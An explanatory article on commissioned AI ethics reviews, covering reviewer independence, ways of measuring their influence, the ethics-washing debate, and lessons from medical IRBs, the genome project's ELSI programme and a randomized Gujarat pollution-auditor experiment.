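# What happens when an organization commissions an ethics review of the AI it deploys

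## What is a commissioned AI ethics review, and how can its influence be measured?

A commissioned AI ethics review is an assessment of an AI system's ethics or safety for which the organization deploying the system orders, pays for or hosts the work, or appoints the reviewers. The deploying organization is the body that decides to put the system into use, such as an army, a police force, a welfare agency or a software company. It may have built the system or bought it. It usually gives the reviewers a written brief that sets the question, the system and the deadline. After the review, it decides what to do with the advice.

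Reviews of this kind spread in the late 2010s, after scandals over online disinformation, harvested personal data, biased algorithms and military contracts. Statements of principle came first. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites a count of 36 prominent ones, including 2 from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and others backed their principles with ethics teams and advisory boards. An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the organization under review hires the reviewer. The rationale is that the organization holds the records and can act on the advice before anyone gets hurt.

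### The forms a review takes

The simplest form is the one-off report. An organization asks a consultant, a law firm or a temporary panel a question, receives an answer and has no further obligation to the reviewers. Armed forces and government departments commission reports like this, and companies tend to commission one after a scandal.

Some organizations have a standing ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Technology companies set up most of the well-known ones, but the British Ministry of Defence also has a panel. Some boards sit inside the company, like Microsoft's Aether Committee, which advises the leadership on AI. Others are separate legal bodies under contract, like Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram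 posts.

In an audit, someone other than the builders checks a system or an organization against a stated standard. Companies generally hire their own auditors. An impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom a system may harm and how. These assessments are usually done for public agencies, often by the agencies' own staff.

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, run or commission safety evaluations before release. Testers check, for example, whether a model helps with cyberattacks or does things its developer never intended. Funded research is the loosest form of commissioned review. A company pays a university or institute to study AI ethics in general rather than a particular system, often without a brief. We include it because companies cite such research to support their own ethics programmes.

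### The parts of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on at least six separate things: who pays the reviewers, who picks them, what they may see, whether they may publish, whether the organization must obey them, and who can dismiss them. A review can be independent in some of these ways but not others, so calling a reviewer "independent" is not very informative.

Meta's Oversight Board is the standard mixed case. As Schuett and colleagues describe it, Meta pays money into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a company that contracts the board's members. The budget was about $20 million a year. Meta also appoints the trustees, who appoint the members. Yet members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and their rulings on individual posts bind the company, a power no other AI ethics board could claim in 2023. If Meta refused to comply, the worst legal consequence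 would be liability for breach of contract. Bietti (2021), in the journal version of *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, points out that the board's narrow remit leaves Facebook free to develop the algorithms that choose what users see.

An internal committee such as Aether has nearly the opposite profile. Insiders can get information more easily because they know whom to ask, but senior management can disband the committee at will, and its members have little protection if they press for something unwelcome. An academic who tests a product through its public website isn't chosen or paid by the company and can't be fired by it, but has no access to its internal files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld bad results.

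Brundage and colleagues report that when developers do give outsiders access to non-public material, they use one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits which found that many "external" assessments were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of negative findings.

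Recent proposals each try to fix one part of the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would have both sides agree, before the work begins, to give reviewers the same access as the developer's own senior staff, so that the company cannot restrict access once a finding looks awkward. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) judges independence by who can remove a member and who pays them, and would bar funders from seeing a judgement early unless they are the organization being judged. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses how to separate payer from evaluator, including how to collect a common fund and divide it among qualified evaluators. None of these proposals would oblige a company to act on what the reviewer finds, because that requires giving reviewers authority, which companies have been slowest to grant.

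### A scale of uptake

Uptake means what the organization does with the advice. Six outcomes cover most cases.

| Outcome | What the organization does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Abandons the system, or the use under review | A dated plan and a cancellation |
| Delayed | Deploys later than it had planned | The original date and the actual one |
| Changed | Deploys a different design, a narrower use or new safeguards | Versions from before and after the review |
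| Adopted on paper only | Accepts the advice in public, with no traceable difference in practice | A policy or statement with nothing to match it in the system |
| Ignored | Goes ahead as planned, with or without a reply | Advice on record and an unaltered system |
| Reviewers removed | Dismisses the reviewers, dissolves the board or cuts it out of the process | A dismissal, a dissolution or a rewritten brief |

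The first five outcomes are ordered from most to least effect on the system. Removal describes what happens to the reviewers, and it can accompany any of the others. For example, an organization might cancel a project and then dissolve the board that objected to it. A full account of a case records what happened to both the system and the reviewers. It also needs a date, because an organization can revive a cancelled system two years later under another name.

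### Why influence is hard to measure

Most records of ethics reviews are private. Microsoft's AI ethics board does not disclose the reasons for its decisions, according to Bietti, and Apple barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances. When a company does disclose information, it is often the only source. Schuett and colleagues write that an internal DeepMind committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes, but their source is a post by DeepMind. The account may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company can check it.

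A review can also have effects that go unrecorded, so a count of the reviewers' decisions will miss them. Staff who expect a refusal may drop an idea before they write it up. They may also keep an active project away from the reviewers, as Axon did when it announced taser-equipped drones for schools without first consulting its ethics board.

Other changes would have happened anyway. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. It already had published ethics principles and internal processes to go with them, so in a simple before-and-after comparison the decision would look like their result. Bietti instead attributes it to political pressure after the murder of George Floyd. The timing supports that reading, and Amazon and Microsoft made similar announcements soon afterwards. Internal advisers may still have made IBM more ready to act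 when the pressure came, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

The measured influence of an ethics review depends heavily on what is counted. In an invented example, staff at an organization have 30 ideas for AI systems. They drop 6 because they expect the ethics board to refuse them, and submit the other 24. The board refuses 4 and approves 20, 12 of them with changes.

| Way of counting (invented figures) | Sum | Result |
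|---|---|---|
| Refusals, as a share of submissions | 4/24 | 17% |
| Every effect, as a share of all ideas (6 dropped, 4 refused, 12 changed) | 22/30 | 73% |
| The same, minus 10 changes that staff would have made anyway | 12/30 | 40% |

The board is the same in every row. The last row comes closest to what "influence" ought to mean, but it is the hardest to fill in because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the board. Let *d*, *r* and *c* be the fractions of the dropped ideas, refusals and changes that were due to the board. The board's influence is (6*d* + 4*r* + 12*c*) / 30. The 40% figure assumes that *d* and *r* are both 1 and that *c* is 2/12. If half of the dropped ideas would have been dropped anyway for lack of money, *d* falls to 1/2 and the result falls to 9/30, or 30%.

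Outsiders usually see only a board's refusals, and sometimes not even those. A refusal rate of 17% could come from a weak board or from one so formidable that staff bring it only safe proposals. The formula also treats a reworded consent notice the same as a cancelled weapon, so a percentage means little unless it is reported with the scale of uptake.

The best evidence of influence in a real case is a dated plan, followed by a reviewer's objection and then a change to the plan that nothing else explains. Few public cases include all three. Interviews with staff can reveal some of the ideas that were dropped, though people who work alongside a board may have reasons to flatter it or complain about it.

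### The ethics-washing debate

Critics argue that ethics reviews have little influence and that the organizations commissioning them prefer it that way. "Ethics washing" is the charge that an organization uses ethics work to look responsible or to avoid regulation without changing what it does. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, takes the term from a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner argues that "ethics" had become a new name for industry self-regulation. He describes a member of DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, and who blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with no legal basis. He sets minimum conditions for taking ethics work seriously, including early participation by outsiders, independent external oversight, published reasons for decisions,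 and a clear statement of what happens when an ethical commitment conflicts with the law.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge of ethics washing as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the EU in 2018 and 2019. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 52 members: 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only 4 of the 52 were philosophers. He defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. His main evidence was the removal of the "red lines", uses of AI that the group had meant to rule out absolutely. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* includes a similar account from another participant, Pachl, who said that the head of the industry association Digitaleurope had made sure the term was removed from the document. The association's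 head declined to comment.

That is fairly good evidence that industry members shaped the text, but weaker evidence that the guidelines held back the law. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. In 2024, the EU passed the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright. The guidelines therefore did not replace regulation there, though they may have affected its timing.

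Funded research has faced the same accusation. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame draws on 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. He distinguishes three policies toward a technology: voluntary principles alone, mild rules that require technical adjustments, and restrictive rules that curb or ban its use. He argues that industry prefers the first two and that the research it sponsors helps keep discussion on them. His most concrete case concerns the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies. In 2018 it drafted a statement for California's courts on software that scores defendants before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues opposed any use of such software, while the draft treated better data and safeguards as the solution. After they objected, the final text acknowledged that many experts reject detention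 based on a score alone, without an individual hearing, but it kept its list of minimum requirements for responsible use. On the scale above, this counts as a change to a document with no visible effect on any system.

Ochigame quotes internal emails, which makes his account of the Partnership hard to dismiss. His larger claim, that company money steered a whole field, rests mostly on how closely scholars' writing matched what sponsors wanted. That match could also arise if companies funded people who already agreed with them. He grants that some of the research is "useful and nuanced".

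The best-known reply comes from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti. The first version of her *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) coins the term "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake, which is to treat ethics as nothing more than boards, codes and public relations, and then dismiss moral philosophy along with them. She traces it to three misunderstandings: that ethics is only a façade for bad conduct, that it competes with political organizing, and that it is academic talk of no practical use. She answers that critics of ethics washing are doing ethics themselves. Anyone who says that a company wrongs people by selling a surveillance tool, or that the law should forbid it, is making a moral argument.

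In the 2021 version, Bietti argues that in-house ethics work mostly fails by moral philosophy's own standards. It does society little good because the company sets its limits. It loses much of its value as inquiry when the reviewer may ask whether a face-recognition system is equally accurate for black and white people but not whether the police should have it. It can also reassure the public about practices that should be opposed. She allows for exceptions.

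The two camps disagree less about companies than their labels suggest, but they differ on what has gone wrong. One holds that ethics is the wrong tool, in which case better terms for reviewers will not help much and the effort should go into law. The other blames who pays, who sets the question and who decides. If it is right, reviews under better terms should lead to more systems being stopped, delayed or changed, which can be checked against the record. The dispute continues. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, a 2026 post on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, says that companies hire ethicists to rubber-stamp projects while refusing any change that would slow development. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that attacks on AI can become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody.

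The charge of ethics washing also combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect, and one can be true without the other. A company may set up a board for publicity and then find the board hard to overrule. Another may ask for advice in good faith and shelve it when a competitor launches first. Outsiders usually can't establish a company's motives, but they can sometimes find records of whether it followed the advice.

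## What happened when medicine and genetics set up their own ethics review?

Medicine has been reviewing its own ethics for much longer than the AI industry has, and some of its reviewers can stop a project, a power that AI ethics boards almost never get. Reviewers gained that power after a scandal. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, summarizes the history in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began studying hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without, to record the disease's natural course. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

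Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. Any institution that wanted money from the federal health department (HHS) for research on human subjects had to set up an institutional review board, or IRB. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Before a study starts, the members check that its risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the benefits, and that the researchers will get the subjects' informed consent and protect their privacy. The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it.

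Most institutional review boards (IRBs) sit inside the university or hospital whose research they review, much like a company's in-house ethics committee. The difference is that, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, the institution's officials may not approve a study without the board's approval, though they may block one it has approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same rule for research on the drugs and medical devices it regulates. This rule makes an IRB's review binding, even though the board is not independent of the institution in most other ways.

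### How good is a veto?

A veto is only useful if the people holding it notice bad projects. Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested whether review boards would notice one by inventing a medical-device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and an implant to help women heal after surgery. Kutz (2009) reported the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. The fictitious implant matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators sent the study plan to three private boards that review other organizations' research.

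Two of the boards asked for more than the investigators could fake. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The other wanted the diagram the surgeon would use to record his incisions, and one of its members later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read, then approved the study seven to none. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and the board never checked the FDA's public database. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

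ProPublica identified the third board as Coast IRB, a Colorado firm. Coast admitted that it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions", agreed not to take on new FDA-regulated studies, and later closed.

The investigators also set up a fake review board that had a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" HHS registered the board, and a real company then asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. According to Kutz, the board could have approved the site without registering with anyone, because the trial was privately funded and involved no product regulated by the FDA. HHS had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and related applications a month, and its officials said they did not check whether the information in them was true.

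Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, and the investigators had picked boards with light paperwork. The test does show a problem with letting the reviewed party choose its reviewer. Suppose every board wrongly approves a dangerous study 10% of the time, boards err independently, and a sponsor need not mention earlier refusals. The chance that at least one of *n* boards approves the study is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one board and 41% for five. These numbers are invented, and real boards' errors are surely correlated to some extent, since a badly written plan looks bad to everyone. Still, a board's refusal is much less binding if the sponsor can take the same plan to another board.

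### The move to commercial boards

Sponsors have been sending more of their studies to outside boards. GAO calls a board "independent" if it isn't affiliated with an organization that conducts or sponsors research, a definition that includes some non-profits as well as businesses. In the FDA's data on trials of investigational drugs, independent boards' share of reviews rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, though pandemic restrictions on universities may have inflated the figures for the last two years. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or roughly 44% of all reviews in the data that year.

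Speed is a large part of the attraction of independent boards. Two of them told GAO that they took about 3 weeks to reach final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18. Some of the extra 15 weeks is spent waiting rather than reviewing, because university boards meet less often and rely on unpaid members with other jobs. They also spend time improving a study's design, which may help science without making anyone safer.

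Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that private investors' emphasis on profit or speed had made boards less attentive to possible harm. Three thought that a for-profit board might approve a study quickly to satisfy a client. Others praised the firms' well-trained staff. Some firms separate business from review by barring sales staff from the board or withholding study plans from investors. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has tested it properly, and GAO did not compare the decisions of commercial and university boards on similar studies.

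University boards have conflicts of their own. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic IRB members in which 25% of those who reported a conflict of interest said they had voted on a study where they had one. Federal rules forbid this, but they don't cover conflicts that arise when the whole institution stands to gain from a study, and they leave boards to write their own policies.

Government inspectors rarely check any of this. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the HHS office that oversees research ethics aims for three or four routine inspections a year. There are about 2,300 boards, so inspecting each one once would take around 17 years. The inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations. Nearly fifty years after the National Research Act, neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure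 it.

### The genome project's ethics programme

IRBs also have a narrow brief. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* cites the federal rule that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Those effects were the main concern about the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Insurers or employers might use genetic tests to turn people away, and the history of forced sterilization and Nazi eugenics made the danger easy to imagine.

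James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in October 1988 that part of its budget would go to studying its effects on society. This led to a programme on ethical, legal and social implications, usually called ELSI. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) trace its history in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*. NIH's genome centre first gave the programme 3% of its budget and raised this to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other main US sponsor, contributed 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore pressed an official about it at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for NIH. The NIH programme's yearly budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020.

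The fixed share meant that nobody at the genome centre could cut off the programme's money after an unwelcome finding, but it did not protect the advisers. A working group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists steered the programme and drew up policy options. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned, complaining that the centre interfered in the group's budget and position statements. She also said that Collins had begun to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist without a vote. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing its opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

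Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then ordered an outside evaluation. The evaluators concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body and recommended moving the policy work to a new committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned. Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to rein in a group whose agenda did not suit NIH, or that the evaluation may have moved the group's policy work to bodies better placed to do it. HHS set up a committee on genetic testing in 1998, which gives the second explanation some support. On the scale of uptake, the episode still counts as reviewers losing their place after a dispute with the organization they advised.

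Even before the resignations, critics had complained that the programme had no way to influence decisions. In 1992 a House committee reported that the programme was designed mainly to support academic research, and recommended a separate advisory commission. In 2005 the programme's own advisers wrote that a research programme inside the government could not by law present specific policy recommendations to Congress or the president.

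Watson may have wanted it that way. Andrews, a critic, recalled Watson telling a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", though he could have been joking. A second remark, "It kept us from being attacked", points the same way. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* takes it from a 1996 commentary in *Science*.

The programme's defenders answer that it has influenced laws and research practices. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, grant that it began as a political afterthought but say it gradually became integral to the genome project. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, and to a government report that was part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. They also credit it with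 better consent forms for genetic studies and with NIH's rules for sharing genomic data.

Their influence is clearest in health insurance. An ELSI task force passed its recommendations to the White House group on health-care reform, which put them in its 1993 bill. The bill failed, but under a law passed in 1996, a genetic test result did not count as a pre-existing condition if the person was not ill.

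It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Genetic discrimination was an obvious issue with plenty of other campaigners, and Dolan works at a research centre that the ELSI programme funds. But lawmakers had hardly any research on the subject to draw on before the programme, so it probably had some effect. It mostly affected insurers, employers and patent holders. Consent and data-sharing rules changed how scientists did genetic research, but Dolan and colleagues list no case in which the programme stopped or delayed the sequencing itself. Similarly, a company that funds general research on AI ethics might reasonably expect it to have some influence on later law and little on the company's own next release.

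Dolan and colleagues conclude that agencies outside NIH should make national policy on science. They also think it would be a mistake to require every ELSI project to show an effect on policy. That seems right, but someone else then has to take the findings to policymakers.

### Paid ethicists in biotechnology

Biotechnology companies soon began hiring ethicists directly. Geron, a Californian company, paid for the university research that first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which the scientists announced in November 1998. It set up an ethics advisory board that same year, but the research was already under way, so the board could not advise on whether to fund it. In 1999 the board published its conditions for such research in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. They included informed consent from the couples who donated embryos, a ban on cloning for human reproduction,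 and review by an independent ethics board as well as an IRB. These were serious conditions, and publishing them was more than most AI ethics boards have done.

Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, became the best-known critic of such arrangements. In his 2001 *American Prospect* article *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, he argued that paid ethicists look like watchdogs but that companies can use them as show dogs. A company gains credibility from having a respected ethicist on its payroll, whatever she advises, and if she becomes a nuisance, it can hire someone else. The ethicists who stay in business will therefore tend to be the ones companies find agreeable, even if no one is bribed.

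A task force of bioethicists replied in *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody and colleagues, 2002) that companies face real ethical questions and may legitimately pay for help with them if safeguards such as disclosure address the conflict of interest. One task force member, Laurie Zoloth, had served on Geron's board. Defenders of paid advice also point out that hospitals and universities pay the ethicists who judge their conduct, so if ethicists refused all such money, almost nobody would be left to do the work.

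The comparison with hospitals is partly fair, but a professor's salary seldom depends on a single opinion, while a consultant's next contract easily can. Disclosure doesn't remove that pressure, although it helps readers discount the advice. Industry-sponsored drug trials offer much better data than corporate ethics boards do on whether the pressure changes what ethicists conclude.

### Stanford's review of AI research

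In 2020 a group at Stanford University tried to combine the scope of the genome programme with some of the authority of an IRB. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, the Ethics and Society Review. Most AI research does not study human subjects, so IRBs generally do not review it. But researchers need funding, so the group persuaded the university's AI institute to withhold grants until applicants had completed an ethics review.

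Along with their proposal, applicants submit a short statement of the project's risks to society, to particular groups within it, and to the rest of the world. They must also name a principle for reducing each risk and explain how the project's design applies it. The organizers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to list risks and then explain why they were unlikely.

The institute first picks the proposals it wants to fund on scientific merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the hardest cases. It recommends some proposals at once and sends others back with questions. Its chairs then work with the researchers until the panel finds their plan adequate. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding. The review is mandatory, but the panel is legally only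 advisory because the institute insisted on keeping the final decision.

One project proposed AI tutoring systems for schools. The panel asked whether the systems would displace teachers, which children the data would represent, and whether software rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the system with diverse groups of students. Another team wanted to detect stress in people at work, which an oppressive employer could easily misuse. The team promised to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper it published. The tutoring team's commitments change what it will build and test, while the stress-detection team's promise depends on later developers reading the papers and caring about privacy.

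In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It sent back all 6 of the large proposals and 10 of the seed proposals, and eventually supported all 41. Its influence therefore looks greater if measured by how many proposals it sent back than by how many it ultimately refused to support.

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals the panel opposed in the end | 0 of 41 |
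| Proposals sent back for a response | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| Seed proposals where the panel raised a new ethical issue | 26 of 35 (74%) |
| Survey respondents who said the process influenced their design | 58% |
| Interviewees who named a concrete change | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The last row probably best shows what had changed by then. Two interviewees described significant changes, and one of them had rebuilt a smart-buildings project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape their work, but it was too early to say how. Five reported no change. The remaining interviewee said the panel's advice might have helped, but it concerned data the team had already collected.

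The survey was small. Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered it, and Stanford puts the 95% confidence interval around the 58% figure at 37% to 77%. The organizers helped run the evaluation, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. The evaluation had no measure of what applicants thought about ethics beforehand, and a few had chosen the grant because of the review. All the respondents said they would take part again, but 37% of those whose proposals had passed without questions would do so only if required, which is a decent argument for making the review compulsory.

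The scheme has continued. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants, wrote to the National Science Foundation with scholars from the review and reported over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, worth over $67 million. Panels or applicants had identified bias as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team was building software to predict which new chemicals are toxic, and realized that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more help, which led the panel to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The letter doesn't give the number of proposals refused or redesigned, so it provides little evidence of whether the review's influence has grown.

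### From research to products

All of these bodies review research, and an IRB's veto depends on a study having a clear starting point, before which nobody may enrol a subject. Changes to the study's design also go back to the board. Products often lack such a starting point, and an AI system keeps changing after release as the developer updates the model or customers find uses for it that nobody reviewed. A deploying organization could likewise send every substantial change back to its reviewers, but the organization itself would usually decide which changes are substantial.

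Consent does not transfer well either. IRBs protect identifiable people who can read a form and decline to take part. Nobody asks benefits claimants for consent before an algorithm scores their claims, and many people affected by an AI system never learn that it exists. Product reviewers need a brief more like Stanford's, which covers people outside the project. Some companies have moved in this direction for their research. Bernstein and colleagues credit Microsoft's research ethics programme, established in 2013, with taking an unusually broad view of who might be harmed.

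The lesson about timing carries over more easily. Geron's board came after the funding decision, and one Stanford team heard about a problem after collecting its data. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a review before granting another resource that projects need early, such as permission to hire staff. A company that trains large models could do the same with computing time.

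Company staff might not be as cooperative as Stanford's researchers. The panel's exchanges with applicants took a week or two, and no rival was about to launch the same project. A product team that waits two months for an answer may lose customers, and its managers can estimate how many. All 41 academic teams reached an agreement with their reviewers, but these differences make that weak evidence about what would happen before a commercial launch.

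An IRB's veto also comes from outside the institution. It applies to research that receives federal money or involves products the FDA regulates, and the surgical trial whose organizers approached GAO's fake board did neither. A company that funds its own AI system for an unregulated use is in much the same position. The law may require an audit, but otherwise any veto the company's reviewers hold comes from its own rules, which it can rewrite.

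## Does paying the reviewer change the finding?

Bioethicists argued for years about whether a company's money sways the people it hires for moral advice, but neither side had experimental evidence. Economists have since run an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. It is probably the best evidence available on whether reviewers become more honest when the organization under review stops choosing and paying them.

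### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, the factory picks an audit firm and pays it directly. The firm sends a team three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator. The safeguards look strict on paper. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off anyone who files false readings.

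The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some people said that a report could be bought for 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

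The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system, which began in 2009, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system started with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant had to use that firm, so it could not shop around for a lenient one or fire one that reported bad news.
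2. The auditor's pay came from a central pool of money raised for the study, not from the plant.
3. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor found, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
4. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

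Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had put 7% of plants over the legal limit for suspended particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the re-checks put 59% over. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low that they looked too good to be true.

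| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Re-checks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

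Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

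Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Closure warnings and power cuts made up under 10% of its responses to plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but over 70% of its responses to plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where somebody was ready to act on them, so better reviews may change little at a company that keeps every decision for itself.

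### What the experiment can't separate

The treated plants got all the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The experiment therefore shows that the combined changes to appointment, payment and checking removed most of the false reports, but not that payment by the plant caused them.

Some evidence suggests which parts of the new system mattered. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own, although the researchers had not randomized its timing. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after an unexpected re-check at one of their plants, but that evidence is tentative. Extra income alone can't explain the difference between the systems, because a firm that worked under both had the same bank balance in each.

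Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency helps auditors win work even when a central pool pays them. The plant can also bribe an auditor assigned by an outsider if nobody re-checks the readings. This seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of AI review schemes that copy only one part.

Evidence from credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies themselves and the other by investors. The ratings diverged more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The study wasn't randomized, but the pattern is hard to explain if payment doesn't matter. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual warning about repeat business. Brundage and colleagues note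 that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting.

A pollution reading has a right answer that a second team can check. Some AI test results can be checked too. If a tester reports that a model failed to break into a practice network, someone else can rerun the test. The opinion that a police force should not have facial recognition can't be re-checked in this way. Ethics reviews contain many such judgements, so a sponsor's influence on them would be harder to detect and correct. The Gujarat plants also had to take part in the scheme, while most AI companies can decline an assessment they don't like.

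### Sponsored trials in medicine

Medicine has no comparable experiment but has far more data. Reports of clinical trials usually name the funder, so researchers can compare the results of company-funded trials with the rest. In 2012, Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, published a review of 48 such comparisons. Company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50 of 100 independently funded trials reported a positive outcome, we would expect about 66 of 100 company-funded ones to do so.

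Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017 as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which included 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the update's results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

This is a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do. It can occur even if the money corrupts no one. A drug company knows a good deal about its drugs before it pays for a large trial, so it presumably funds trials of the promising ones. A public funder may be more willing to test a drug that is less likely to work. Company-funded trials would then report more successes because they were testing better drugs.

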